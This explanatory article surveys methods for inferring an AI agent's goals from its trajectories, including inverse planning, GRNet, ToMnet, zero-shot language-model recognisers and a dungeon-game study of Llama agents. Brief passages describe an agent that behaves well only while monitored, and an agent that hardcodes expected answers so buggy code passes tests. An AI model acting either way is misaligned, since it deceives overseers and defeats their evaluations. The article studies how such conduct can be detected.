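# Inferring an AI agent's objectives from its behaviour

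## What does it mean to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour?

Inferring an AI agent's objective from its behaviour means working out what the agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it observed and did. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Many current agents run on a language model (the underlying model), which reads a description of the situation and chooses the next action. The observer can be a person, a statistical model or a classifier, which is a program that sorts examples into categories. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of the problem, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

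One example is the text game that Starace and Soule (2026) built for *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, in which a language model agent moves through a ten-by-ten grid of rooms, from an entrance to an exit, and comes across people and objects on the way. One object is a golden idol, valuable but heavy enough to slow the agent down. Starace and Soule scored each choice by how well it fits each of several motives. For an agent that wants wealth, taking the idol scores 10 and leaving it scores 0. The scores are reversed for an agent in a hurry, and are 4 and 6 for one that likes to explore.

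Suppose the entrance and the exit are in opposite corners, so the shortest route takes 18 moves. An agent leaves that route, enters the room with the idol, picks it up, and reaches the exit after 24 moves. The agent may have wanted the idol, it may have wanted to look around and taken the idol because it was there, or it may have lost its way.

Researchers call a setting like this a grid world. It has a board of cells, a small set of moves, and fixed rules for what each move does (for example, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is). The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its observations and actions. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. A trajectory is a sample from the policy. The sample here is small, because it doesn't show what the agent would have done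 in the 75 or more rooms it never entered. An observer who says "it wants gold" is also making a claim about how the agent would act in those rooms.

One way to make the claim exact is to write down a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and assume that the agent acts to maximise the total. If the reward function subtracts 1 point per move and adds 10 for the idol, the direct route scores −18 and the detour scores −24 + 10 = −14, so the detour is better. If it instead subtracts 1 point per move, adds 2 for every new room and gives nothing for the idol, the direct route scores 18. The detour scores 24 if it never crosses itself, so it is again the better choice.

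Many objectives can fit the same behaviour, but these two do not fit it equally well. The agent left after 24 moves. If it gained 2 points for each new room and lost 1 for each move, every new room would be a net gain, so an agent maximising its total would have visited nearly the whole grid before leaving.

### Objective, belief, capability and instruction

For the purpose of prediction, an agent's objective is what its choices tend to bring about, described in a way that predicts further choices. Inferring it is difficult because the same behaviour could also come from a false belief, a lack of skill or a line in the agent's instructions.

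A belief is what the agent takes to be true about its surroundings. An agent that only wants to leave will go the long way round if it believes the exit is in the wrong corner, and it will carry the idol if it thinks the idol is a key. Chalmers (2025), discussing safety in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has war as its goal. Because beliefs and goals jointly produce actions, researchers often set up the problem so that the agent has no false beliefs. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) assumes that the agents in its mazes can see everything relevant, and Arghal and colleagues showed their agent the whole grid. An agent working on the open web cannot see everything relevant to its task.

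An observer who knows an agent's objective may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to get the best average outcome for patients whose blood pressure also affects their disease. Two different models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome depend on one another fit all the data from the AI's training environment. The AI then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. For these patients, the expected outcomes are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B under one model, but 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B under the other. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses can't tell which treatment it will choose.

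Capability is what the agent is able to do. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes to reach a marked square. As the mazes got larger and had more walls, a smaller share of its moves lay on a shortest path. The task was the same and only harder, but someone watching the trajectories might well have concluded that the agent had begun to pursue exploration as a goal. Arghal and colleagues also tested language model agents on grids that the agents could see only in part. There the agents doubled back needlessly, which looks even more like curiosity.

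Some detours are harder to attribute to a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues put a key in one of the mazes but no door for it to open. The agent could solve this maze, reaching its goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% took it towards the key. The agent might want keys, but a learned association between keys and locked doors would produce the same moves.

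An instruction is what somebody told the agent to do. Starace and Soule gave their agents motives by writing them into the prompt, and the prompt for wealth begins, "If it has value, you must have it." An agent that takes the idol under this prompt may only be following the instruction, and might leave the idol if the instruction were removed. Agents can also fail to follow their instructions. In one episode, an agent told to play a chaotic evil character in a hurry met a prison warden who offered it power over helpless prisoners, and it reported the abuse to higher authorities. Starace and Soule think that the safety training of the underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, probably explains such choices. The company that deploys an agent usually knows what it instructed the agent to do, but it needs to find out what the agent's choices bring about, including in situations the instructions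 don't cover.

### Scoring an inference

To check whether an inferred objective is right, researchers need to know the agent's true objective, and for most agents nobody does. They therefore assign objectives to agents themselves and use these as the ground truth for scoring an observer's guesses. Starace and Soule, for example, gave each agent one of four motivations (wealth, safety, speed, or wanderlust, their word for exploration) and one of nine moral profiles, ranging from lawful good to chaotic evil.

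A classifier learns from training data, here trajectories with the correct label attached, and researchers then test it on data not used in training. Starace and Soule split 10,338 episodes, each a complete run of the game, into 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the classifier and 15% for the final test. The classifier's accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the share that blind guessing would get right. If all labels are equally common, chance is 1 in 4 for the motivations, 1 in 9 for the moral profiles and 1 in 36 for both at once. An accuracy of one third is therefore only slightly better than chance for the motivations, but three times the chance level for the moral profiles.

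This kind of ground truth records only the instruction the agent was given. A high score shows that the observer can recover the objective stated in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the agent would keep pursuing that objective under a different prompt.

### Two readings of "the agent has goal G"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goals as predictive descriptions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get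 what it wants. Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. On his account, even a thermostat meets this standard, though only barely.

The obvious objection is that, by this standard, any object has objectives. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and its behaviour would fit. He answered that this description doesn't help the audience predict anything they couldn't predict before, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

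The same answer applies to the idol. After one detour, "it wanted gold" is not much more informative than the story about the lectern. It becomes informative when it predicts what the agent will do about a silver cup three rooms later, and does so better than "it likes to wander" or "it gets lost". Bellot and colleagues apply the same standard to a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold brings a shortage of food. That description is useful because it helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

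On the other reading, "the agent has goal G" means that some internal state represents G and steers the agent towards it. Dennett distinguished the two claims. He thought it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern which beliefs and desires capture. The claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces that behaviour was a further hypothesis, which he thought likely to prove true in some form but far from certain. Chalmers, who is interested in the internal states, proposes a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and aims at. For a chess program, an entry might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He traces the difference between the two readings to Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson asked what an interpreter could learn about a person's beliefs and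 desires from behaviour alone, while Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both kinds of question about language models, examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act.

The readings differ most over an agent that behaves well because good behaviour currently serves some other end. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to look beyond behaviour. An observer who calls this agent helpful is wrong if goals are internal states. If goals are predictive descriptions, whether the observer is right depends on which situations the prediction has to cover. "It wants to help" may predict every action in the monitored episodes and then fail in the first unmonitored one. Behaviour can show whether the description predicts well in the kinds of situation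 that the observer has sampled, but it is only indirect evidence about what the system represents.

### Origins

The oldest computational work on the problem is plan recognition, which AI researchers took up in the 1970s. A plan recognition program compares the actions it has recorded with a stock of known plans and picks the plan that fits. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, reversing the usual task of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Psychologists applied a similar idea to human observers. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She might be moving erratically, have changed her mind or have just finished an errand. They proposed that people decide between such explanations by inverse planning,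 which means working out how a roughly rational agent would act on each possible goal and then using Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. They tested the proposal against people's judgements of animated figures in mazes. Classifiers trained on agents' traces came largely from video games, where designers wanted to know what type of player they had. Starace and Soule cite work from 2016 in which features built from sequences of actions gave 35% better classification than raw gameplay statistics, and their own study applies the approach to language model agents.

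### Why it matters for deployed agents

Developers mostly judge language model agents by whether they complete the task. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that this hides what developers most need to know, because different strategies can produce the same result. In one of their examples, two agents each get a buggy program to pass every test, one by repairing the underlying fault and the other by writing the expected answers for the failing cases directly into the code. In another, a customer service agent that listens and solves the problem gets the same "satisfied" rating as one that refunds anyone who complains.

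They also state this formally. Let $M$ be the measure of success and $\phi$ the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two policies can score the same on $M$ while differing in $\phi$, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is another function $B$, computed from trajectories, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. For the bug fix, $B$ might include the size and structure of the code changes. For the refunds, $B$ might measure how much the length of the conversation varies with the difficulty of the complaint, since an agent that treats every complaint alike is probably following a script.

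This definition is strict because no $B$ can separate two agents that act identically in every environment the tester tries, so the choice of environments matters as much as the analysis. It is also lenient, because a complete log of the agent's actions would count as a behavioural test for any property that shows up in those actions. The observer would still have to work out how to identify the property from the log.

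The paper argues from invented scenarios and does not measure how often such tests would catch a bad agent. It also points to three real case studies, two of them from its authors' earlier work. In one of those two, they intercepted a web shop's pages on their way to the agent and altered prices, ratings and nudges (small cues that steer a buyer). The leading agents of the time reacted to all of these far more strongly than human shoppers did, which a count of completed purchases would not have shown.

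## How does a classifier turn a sequence of actions into a goal?

An observer can infer an agent's goal from its trajectory in three main ways. One is to train a classifier on trajectories from agents whose goals the observer already knows. Another is to work out how an agent with each possible goal would act, and compare this with what the observed agent did. The newest is to show the trajectory to a language model and ask it what the agent's goal is.

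### Trained sequence classifiers

A sequence classifier turns each time step into a list of numbers, combines the steps, pools them into one summary of the trajectory, and converts that summary into a score for each goal. In *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) built GRNet, a clear example of this approach. GRNet works on problems from automated planning, where an agent has a fixed set of actions and its goal is a set of facts to make true. In the blocks world, for example, the agent picks up blocks and stacks them. With 22 blocks, there are 968 possible actions and 506 possible facts, such as "block C is on block B".

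GRNet receives only the names of some of the agent's actions, in order. Suppose these are "pick up C", "stack C on B" and "pick up F". The network first replaces each action with a vector, called its embedding, whose numbers start out random and change during training. The vectors then go one at a time into an LSTM (long short-term memory network). This is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from each step to the next. At step $t$ it updates the memory $c_t$ by

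$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \hat{c}_t$$

$\hat{c}_t$ is new content, computed from the current action and the previous output. The numbers in $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. The output at each step, $h_t$, is a filtered copy of the memory, so the output after "pick up F" can depend on whether C is already on B.

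GRNet then combines the three outputs, one per action, into a single summary using attention pooling. It computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each step, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Mean pooling is the same calculation with equal weights.

If exactly one of $K$ goals is right, the usual last layer computes a score $z_k$ for each goal and converts the scores into probabilities by $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. GRNet instead gives each of the 506 facts its own score between 0 and 1 for belonging to the agent's goal, then adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal. In an illustration by Chiari and colleagues, the tower with F on C and C on B gets 0.017 + 1.000 = 1.017, while another candidate tower, with G on H and H on F, gets 0.003. One trained network can therefore score any goal made up of the 506 facts.

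A transformer updates each step's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors from other steps, so a late step can draw directly on a much earlier one without a running memory. The vectors also carry information about position, so mean pooling at the end can preserve information about order. Starace and Soule used an LSTM that reads in both directions for their four motivations and a transformer with mean pooling for the moral profiles.

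For each of six planning domains, Chiari and colleagues trained GRNet on 55,000 examples and tested it on new problems. Most of these had 6 to 12 candidate goals, but those in the blocks world had about 20. GRNet chose the right goal in 53% to 77% of cases, depending on the domain, when it saw 30% of the agent's actions, and in 83% to 96% when it saw 70%. They also tested a method that needs no training and relies on landmarks, which are things that every plan for a goal has to include. It favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already in the observed actions. On the same problems, the landmark method scored 39% to 69% with 30% of the actions and 76% to 90% with 70%, even though it got credit whenever the right goal was among several it returned.

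### What totals leave out

A simpler classifier could ignore the sequence and use totals, such as the number of items taken and moves made. Starace and Soule object that totals discard the temporal context needed to distinguish strategies. Suppose the golden idol is nine moves from the entrance and nine from the exit. One agent walks straight to the idol, then takes 15 moves to find its way out. Another wanders for 15 moves before finding the idol, then walks straight out. Both agents make 24 moves and take one item, but only the first went directly to the idol.

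Borrajo and Veloso (2020), in *Domain-independent Generation and Classification of Behavior Traces*, tested a classifier called CABBOT on simulated agents that generate goals, plan how to reach them and carry out the plans. CABBOT had to distinguish between two types of agent, such as taxis and private cars, or money launderers and ordinary bank customers. It stores ten labelled behaviour traces of each type and gives a new trace the label of the most similar stored one.

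The result depends on what "similar" means. One of CABBOT's measures compares only which action names occur in two traces $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$d(t_1,t_2) = 1 - \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of names. Another counts how often each action occurs. For taxis and private cars, the names gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and the counts gave 1.00. Both kinds of car do the same things, but the simulator generated trips for taxis more often. Across all six test settings, counts alone scored 0.95 or more, with no information about order.

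Each test had only 20 traces, so one mistake changed the accuracy by five points. The agents were also designed to act at different rates. In one setting, active and inactive customers of a banking app differed only in how often they had something to do. When Borrajo and Veloso made these rates equal, accuracy fell to 0.55.

*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from 15,002 episodes built from recorded human actions. Scrambling the order of the actions hardly affected recognition of a person's overall intention, but order mattered a great deal for predicting the next action. Knowing the previous action raised by 38.7 percentage points the share of cases in which the right answer was among the top five guesses. A classifier based on action counts is therefore a sensible first comparison for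 any sequence model. Order becomes essential when two goals call for the same actions in different sequences, as with the two agents and the idol.

### Learning about an agent from its past episodes

GRNet classifies each trajectory on its own, but an observer has often watched the same agent before. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that uses those earlier observations. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.) The agents in the experiments moved around 11-by-11 grid worlds with walls and four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every move, and ended the episode by reaching any of the four.

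ToMnet has three networks. The first, the character network, takes the agent's past episodes, with each time step represented as a stack of grids that mark the walls, the objects, the agent's position and its action. An image-processing network turns each stack into a vector, and an LSTM combines these into one short vector per episode. The sum of the episode vectors is the agent's character embedding, which had two or eight numbers. The second network summarises the current episode so far. The third takes the character embedding, this summary and the current state, and predicts the agent's next move, the object it will end up with and the squares it will visit.

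ToMnet is trained only to make accurate predictions about many different agents, without labels for what they want, so its embedding of each agent comes to hold whatever helps to predict that agent. When Rabinowitz and colleagues used an embedding of two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together.

In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty per move (0.5 instead of 0.01) and so generally went for the nearest object. After seeing a single episode in which an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from any starting position. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain and favoured whatever would be nearby next time. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent pick up an idol two steps away should be cautious about inferring that the agent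 wanted the idol, because it may have taken it only because it was close.

The most demanding tests used agents that had learned by trial and error. Some were blind, some saw a small window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions about another 120. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured its loss as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what the agent actually did. For the next move, the average loss fell from 1.12 without the first two networks to 0.73 with both, which means the typical probability of the correct move rose from about 33% to 48%, with five moves to choose from. For the choice of object, the loss fell from 0.36 to 0.14, and most of that drop came from adding the character network alone. When Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the character embeddings between agents, the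 loss rose to 0.78, so the predictions relied on information about the individual agent.

ToMnet could also predict how agents would act on some false beliefs. In some episodes, objects swapped places where the agent could not see them. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, correctly predicted that the agent would act as though nothing had moved. However, the new agents were all of types on which ToMnet had trained. In an earlier experiment with simpler agents, its predictions were worse for types on which it had not trained.

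### Bayesian inverse planning

Inverse planning, the approach Baker and colleagues proposed as an account of human judgement, starts from an explicit model of how an agent chooses. The most common model is the softmax choice rule:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent with goal $g$. It is often minus the cost of the cheapest route to the goal that begins with that action. Better actions are more likely, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks them. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the actions given each goal into the probability of each goal given the actions:

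$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the observer's probability for the goal before seeing any actions. In practice, the observer keeps one number per goal, multiplies it by the probability of each new action under that goal, and rescales the numbers so they add up to 1.

Take an agent in a corridor with a possible goal at each end. The two goals are equally likely beforehand, the agent can step left or right, the value of a step is minus the distance left after it, and $\beta = 1$. If the right-hand goal is $d$ steps away, a step right leaves $d-1$ and a step left leaves $d+1$. An agent that wants the right-hand goal therefore steps right with probability

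$$\frac{e^{-(d-1)}}{e^{-(d-1)} + e^{-(d+1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.881$$

The distance $d$ cancels out, so an agent that wants the right-hand goal steps right with probability 0.881 anywhere between the ends. An agent that wants the left-hand goal steps right with probability 0.119. After one step to the right, the probability of the right-hand goal is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.119), or 0.88. After two steps, it is $0.881^2 / (0.881^2 + 0.119^2)$, or 0.98.

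With $\beta = 0.1$, an agent heading right steps right only 55% of the time. The observer is then 55% sure of the right-hand goal after one step to the right and 60% sure after two, and needs ten to reach 88%. At $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, so the observer learns nothing from its steps. A high $\beta$ can make the observer overconfident. With $\beta = 5$, a single stray step makes the observer more than 99.99% sure of the wrong goal. The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had started out 90% sure of the left-hand goal, one step to the right at $\beta = 1$ would leave the right-hand goal at 45%.

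*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the same form, with distance to the goal in the exponent, as a baseline for simulated pedestrians. In a maze, $Q$ is harder to compute, because the observer has to find the best route to every candidate goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a route-finding algorithm for a human and a robot who cooperate to fetch one of four gems from behind locked doors. The model starts with equal probabilities for the gems and also uses any instruction the human gives the robot. In a test with 20 such scenes, 120 people each judged half of them, and the model's probabilities correlated closely with their judgements (R = 0.96). This is evidence that people reason in a similar way, but it doesn't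 measure how often the model or the people were right.

The softmax rule treats every departure from the best action as random noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the rule because it can handle unsystematic errors, but acknowledges that it leaves out other kinds of imperfect rationality. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may walk down a dead end. Each step lengthens the shortest route to its goal, so the rule counts each one as evidence for some other goal. A better model would attribute all the steps to one planning mistake. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) addresses this by modelling an agent that makes a partial plan, follows it and then plans again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes further and represents mistaken goals, limited planning and slips in execution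 separately.

This difficulty arises in practice with language model agents. The agents that Arghal and colleagues tested strayed more in larger mazes, so a $\beta$ that suits small mazes would be too high for large ones, and the observer would treat the agent's errors as stronger evidence about its goal than they are.

### Asking a language model

A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people and programs do to reach their goals, so it may be able to recognise a goal without further training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on planning problems. The prompt describes the available actions and their effects, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but includes no solved examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. The model has to give every candidate a score, with the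 scores adding up to 1, then list the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning.

Gusmão and colleagues compared four language models with a landmark method on problems from four domains. Blocks World had about 20 candidate goals per problem, and Campus, a simple domain, had two. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, which has very long plans, each had about seven. The recogniser was given between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. They counted an answer as correct if the set of goals returned included the true one, so a recogniser that returned every candidate would have perfect accuracy. They therefore also reported precision, which gives only partial credit when the set includes other goals (one half if two goals are returned, for example).

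Averages over all problems, in per cent:

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 39.4 | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 27.6 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 14.9 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 16.4 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

Accuracy can mislead because a recogniser can raise it by returning more goals. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-4o reached 100% accuracy on Campus by returning an average of 1.9 of the 2 candidates. With the same share of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B had higher accuracy than the landmark method but lower precision, and it returned 4.9 goals on average, against the landmark method's 1.3. With all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B returned only 1.3 goals on average and had the highest precision of any recogniser.

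GPT-4o's accuracy over all domains barely changed whether it saw a tenth of the evidence or all of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about the domain and did not combine the evidence from successive actions. The answer format may have contributed, because the models had to give their scores before their explanations, and a model that did not reason beforehand had to choose its scores immediately. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o would do better if it reasoned first. Longer output alone isn't enough for good results, since Qwen 3.5-9B produced even more tokens and often returned no answer.

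Another problem was that the prompt did not say the list of actions could have gaps. A sequence in which a block is stacked but never picked up looks impossible. In one such case Qwen 3.5-9B did not continue, and in another GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score. The explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o's explanation for one set of scores was that no candidate goal included a certain block, when several did. An observer who uses a language model to infer goals should check its answers against known goals and should not rely on its explanations.

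Some systems use a language model for only part of the inference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) follows the steps of inverse planning. For each candidate goal, a language model predicts what a person with that goal would do, then judges how well the prediction matches what the person did. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model both to choose the Bayesian model's variables and to estimate the probabilities. These estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is when an observer most needs them to be accurate.

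### What each method needs

Training a classifier requires labelled trajectories, and a neural network needs many of them. When Chiari and colleagues cut the training set for one domain to a fifth, or 11,000 examples, GRNet's accuracy fell below 40%, even when given 70% of the actions. They could generate so many examples because they used a planning program to solve invented problems with known goals. This method requires a formal model of the environment, which few real settings have. The alternative is to assign goals to agents and record what they do, as Starace and Soule did.

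Inverse planning needs no labelled agents, but the observer must know each action's effects and cost and choose a value for $\beta$. A language model needs no training trajectories or route-finding algorithm, though Gusmão and colleagues gave theirs a formal description of every action.

Both methods, as tested here, also need a list of candidate goals. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 even when the true goal is missing. Suppose the agent in the corridor only wants to reach a door two steps to its right. By the time it gets there, the observer is 98% sure that it is heading for the far end. A longer list helps, but the computation needed for exact inverse planning grows in proportion to the number of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates candidates from the actions. In a game where an agent spells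 words with lettered blocks, after the agent places "i" on "n", the system proposes "pink" and uses Bayesian inference to weigh it against the other proposals. Inverse reinforcement learning searches among reward functions instead of using a list of goals.

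## How well were four goals recovered from language model agents?

In a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Starace and Soule assigned the agents' goals themselves, so they could train classifiers on labelled trajectories. Their classifiers identified an agent's motivation almost every time, but its moral profile only about a third of the time.

### The dungeon

The prompt told the underlying model, Llama 3.1-8B, that it was playing a character from Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. The four motivations and nine moral profiles combine into 36 characters. The moral profiles come from the game, which sorts characters by how they treat others (good, neutral or evil) and rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). True Neutral is neutral on both. The agent had to stay true to its character and find the exit.

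A room could hold an object, an encounter, or one of each. The objects test the agent's motivation. The table summarises the four prompts and gives the scores for taking or leaving two objects, the golden idol and the "Wheel of Time".

| Motivation | What the prompt asks for | Idol: take / leave | Wheel: take / leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Get anything of value, even at the risk of "life and limb" | 10 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
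| Safety | Put personal safety first and prize items that protect it | 1 / 9 | 2 / 8 |
| Wanderlust | Explore as much as possible and prize items that give more time | 4 / 6 | 9 / 1 |
| Speed | Be efficient and get items that save turns | 0 / 10 | 4 / 6 |

The scores are the designers' judgement of what each character would do, and some of them are debatable. The Wheel of Time takes five turns off the agent's count. Starace and Soule write that this makes it attractive to an agent in a hurry, yet their scores for speed favour leaving it. An agent that followed its prompt by taking the wheel to save turns would therefore lose points.

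Encounters test the moral profile. Each one is a moral dilemma written for one target profile. The agent can choose "engage", which suits that profile, "disrupt", which goes against it, or "ignore", which leaves the encounter in place for later. Each profile has its own scores for these options, although closely related profiles can have identical scores. An agent in the next room may hear or glimpse part of an encounter and can decide whether to get involved.

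In the final version of the game, the agent began each turn by asking one question about the room or the available actions. After receiving an answer, it chose an action and gave a reason. It was told not to mention its motivation or moral profile. It saw at most the last seven turns when choosing an action. An episode normally ended when the agent reached the exit, but the game stopped it after 200 turns.

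Starace and Soule developed the game in three phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 10 × 10 |
| Games played | 19,413 | 6,212 | 17,411 |
| Rooms with encounters | 30% | 30% | 81% |
| Rooms with objects | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Average steps recorded per game | 7.9 | 21.8 | 90.5 |

Phase 2 gave the agents more decisions to make. Phase 3 replaced most of the objects with encounters, to draw out the moral profiles, and added the questions. The final data come from Phase 3 and contain 10,338 episodes with about 1.2 million steps, left after Starace and Soule discarded unfinished games and episodes in which the agent strayed too far from its character.

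### Results for the motivations

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much an agent's choices about a few objects reveal about its motivation. Suppose, for illustration, that agents take objects with the probabilities implied by their scores, so that an agent with wanderlust takes the idol 40% of the time. If the four motivations are equally likely at first and an agent takes the idol, the probability of wealth rises to 67%, with wanderlust at 27%, safety at 7% and speed ruled out. If the agent then takes the Wheel of Time, wealth is at 65% and wanderlust at 33%. Observing its choices about a few more objects would usually be enough to distinguish between these two.

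Starace and Soule's bidirectional LSTM took 4,653 numbers as input for each step. All but 45 were embeddings of six pieces of text: the descriptions of the room, the encounter and the object, the agent's question, its action, and the resulting change in the game. The classifier could therefore use the agent's own words as well as its choices. The other 45 numbers included the agent's position, its progress through the episode and running totals of its actions.

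The sequence models that Starace and Soule trained on Phase 3 games classified the agents' motivations with 98% to 100% accuracy. Each row of the confusion matrix below shows how the final classifier labelled agents with a given true motivation, as percentages averaged over training runs.

| True motivation | Labelled wealth | Labelled safety | Labelled wanderlust | Labelled speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
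| Wealth | 99.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanderlust | 0.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The test set has about 1,550 episodes. If the four motivations are equally common, each has almost 390, so an error rate of 0.5% for one motivation means about two episodes. Every error involves wanderlust, which makes sense because wanderlust gives an agent some reason to pick up treasure and some reason to leave it.

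In Phase 1, Starace and Soule tried three simpler methods that used only totals for each game. Two were versions of naive Bayes, which treats each total as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the probabilities. They scored 47.6% and 51.2%. The third, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and scored 48.3%. Chance is 25%, so the totals do carry information about an agent's motivation, but all three methods were still wrong about half the time. This qualifies Starace and Soule's description of the motivations as recoverable with every architecture they tested.

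A basic LSTM, which is a sequence model, also did poorly at first. In Phase 2 it scored 2.8% at naming the full character (motivation and moral profile together), which is chance for 36 characters. A classifier that always got the motivation right and guessed the moral profile would have scored 11.1%, so this LSTM had learned almost nothing about either. Its score rose to 14.8% when Starace and Soule changed how it pooled the steps, and to 24.2% after three more changes.

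Starace and Soule attribute the gap between the Phase 1 methods and their final models to sequence modelling, but too much else changed to support that conclusion. The Phase 1 games had about eight recorded steps, while the final episodes average more than a hundred. The final classifiers also read text that the totals left out. Counts of actions alone identified Borrajo and Veloso's simulated agents at least 95% of the time, which is another reason for caution. Naive Bayes might do much better with totals from the final episodes, but they report the simple methods only for Phase 1.

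### Results for the moral profiles

On the nine moral profiles, the accuracy of the recurrent networks (LSTMs and similar models) levelled off at about 24%, and the best transformer reached 34.0%. Chance is 11.1%. More evidence helped only a little. When Starace and Soule raised the share of rooms with encounters from 30% to 81%, an LSTM's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 23.0%. Adding the agents' questions to the LSTM's input left its accuracy at 23.0%.

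The simple methods from Phase 1 had already scored between 22.1% and 24.7% on the moral profiles. A recurrent network that processed a long episode full of moral dilemmas step by step therefore did no better than naive Bayes did with the totals from an eight-step game. Any benefit from the order of events did not show up in the networks' accuracy on this task.

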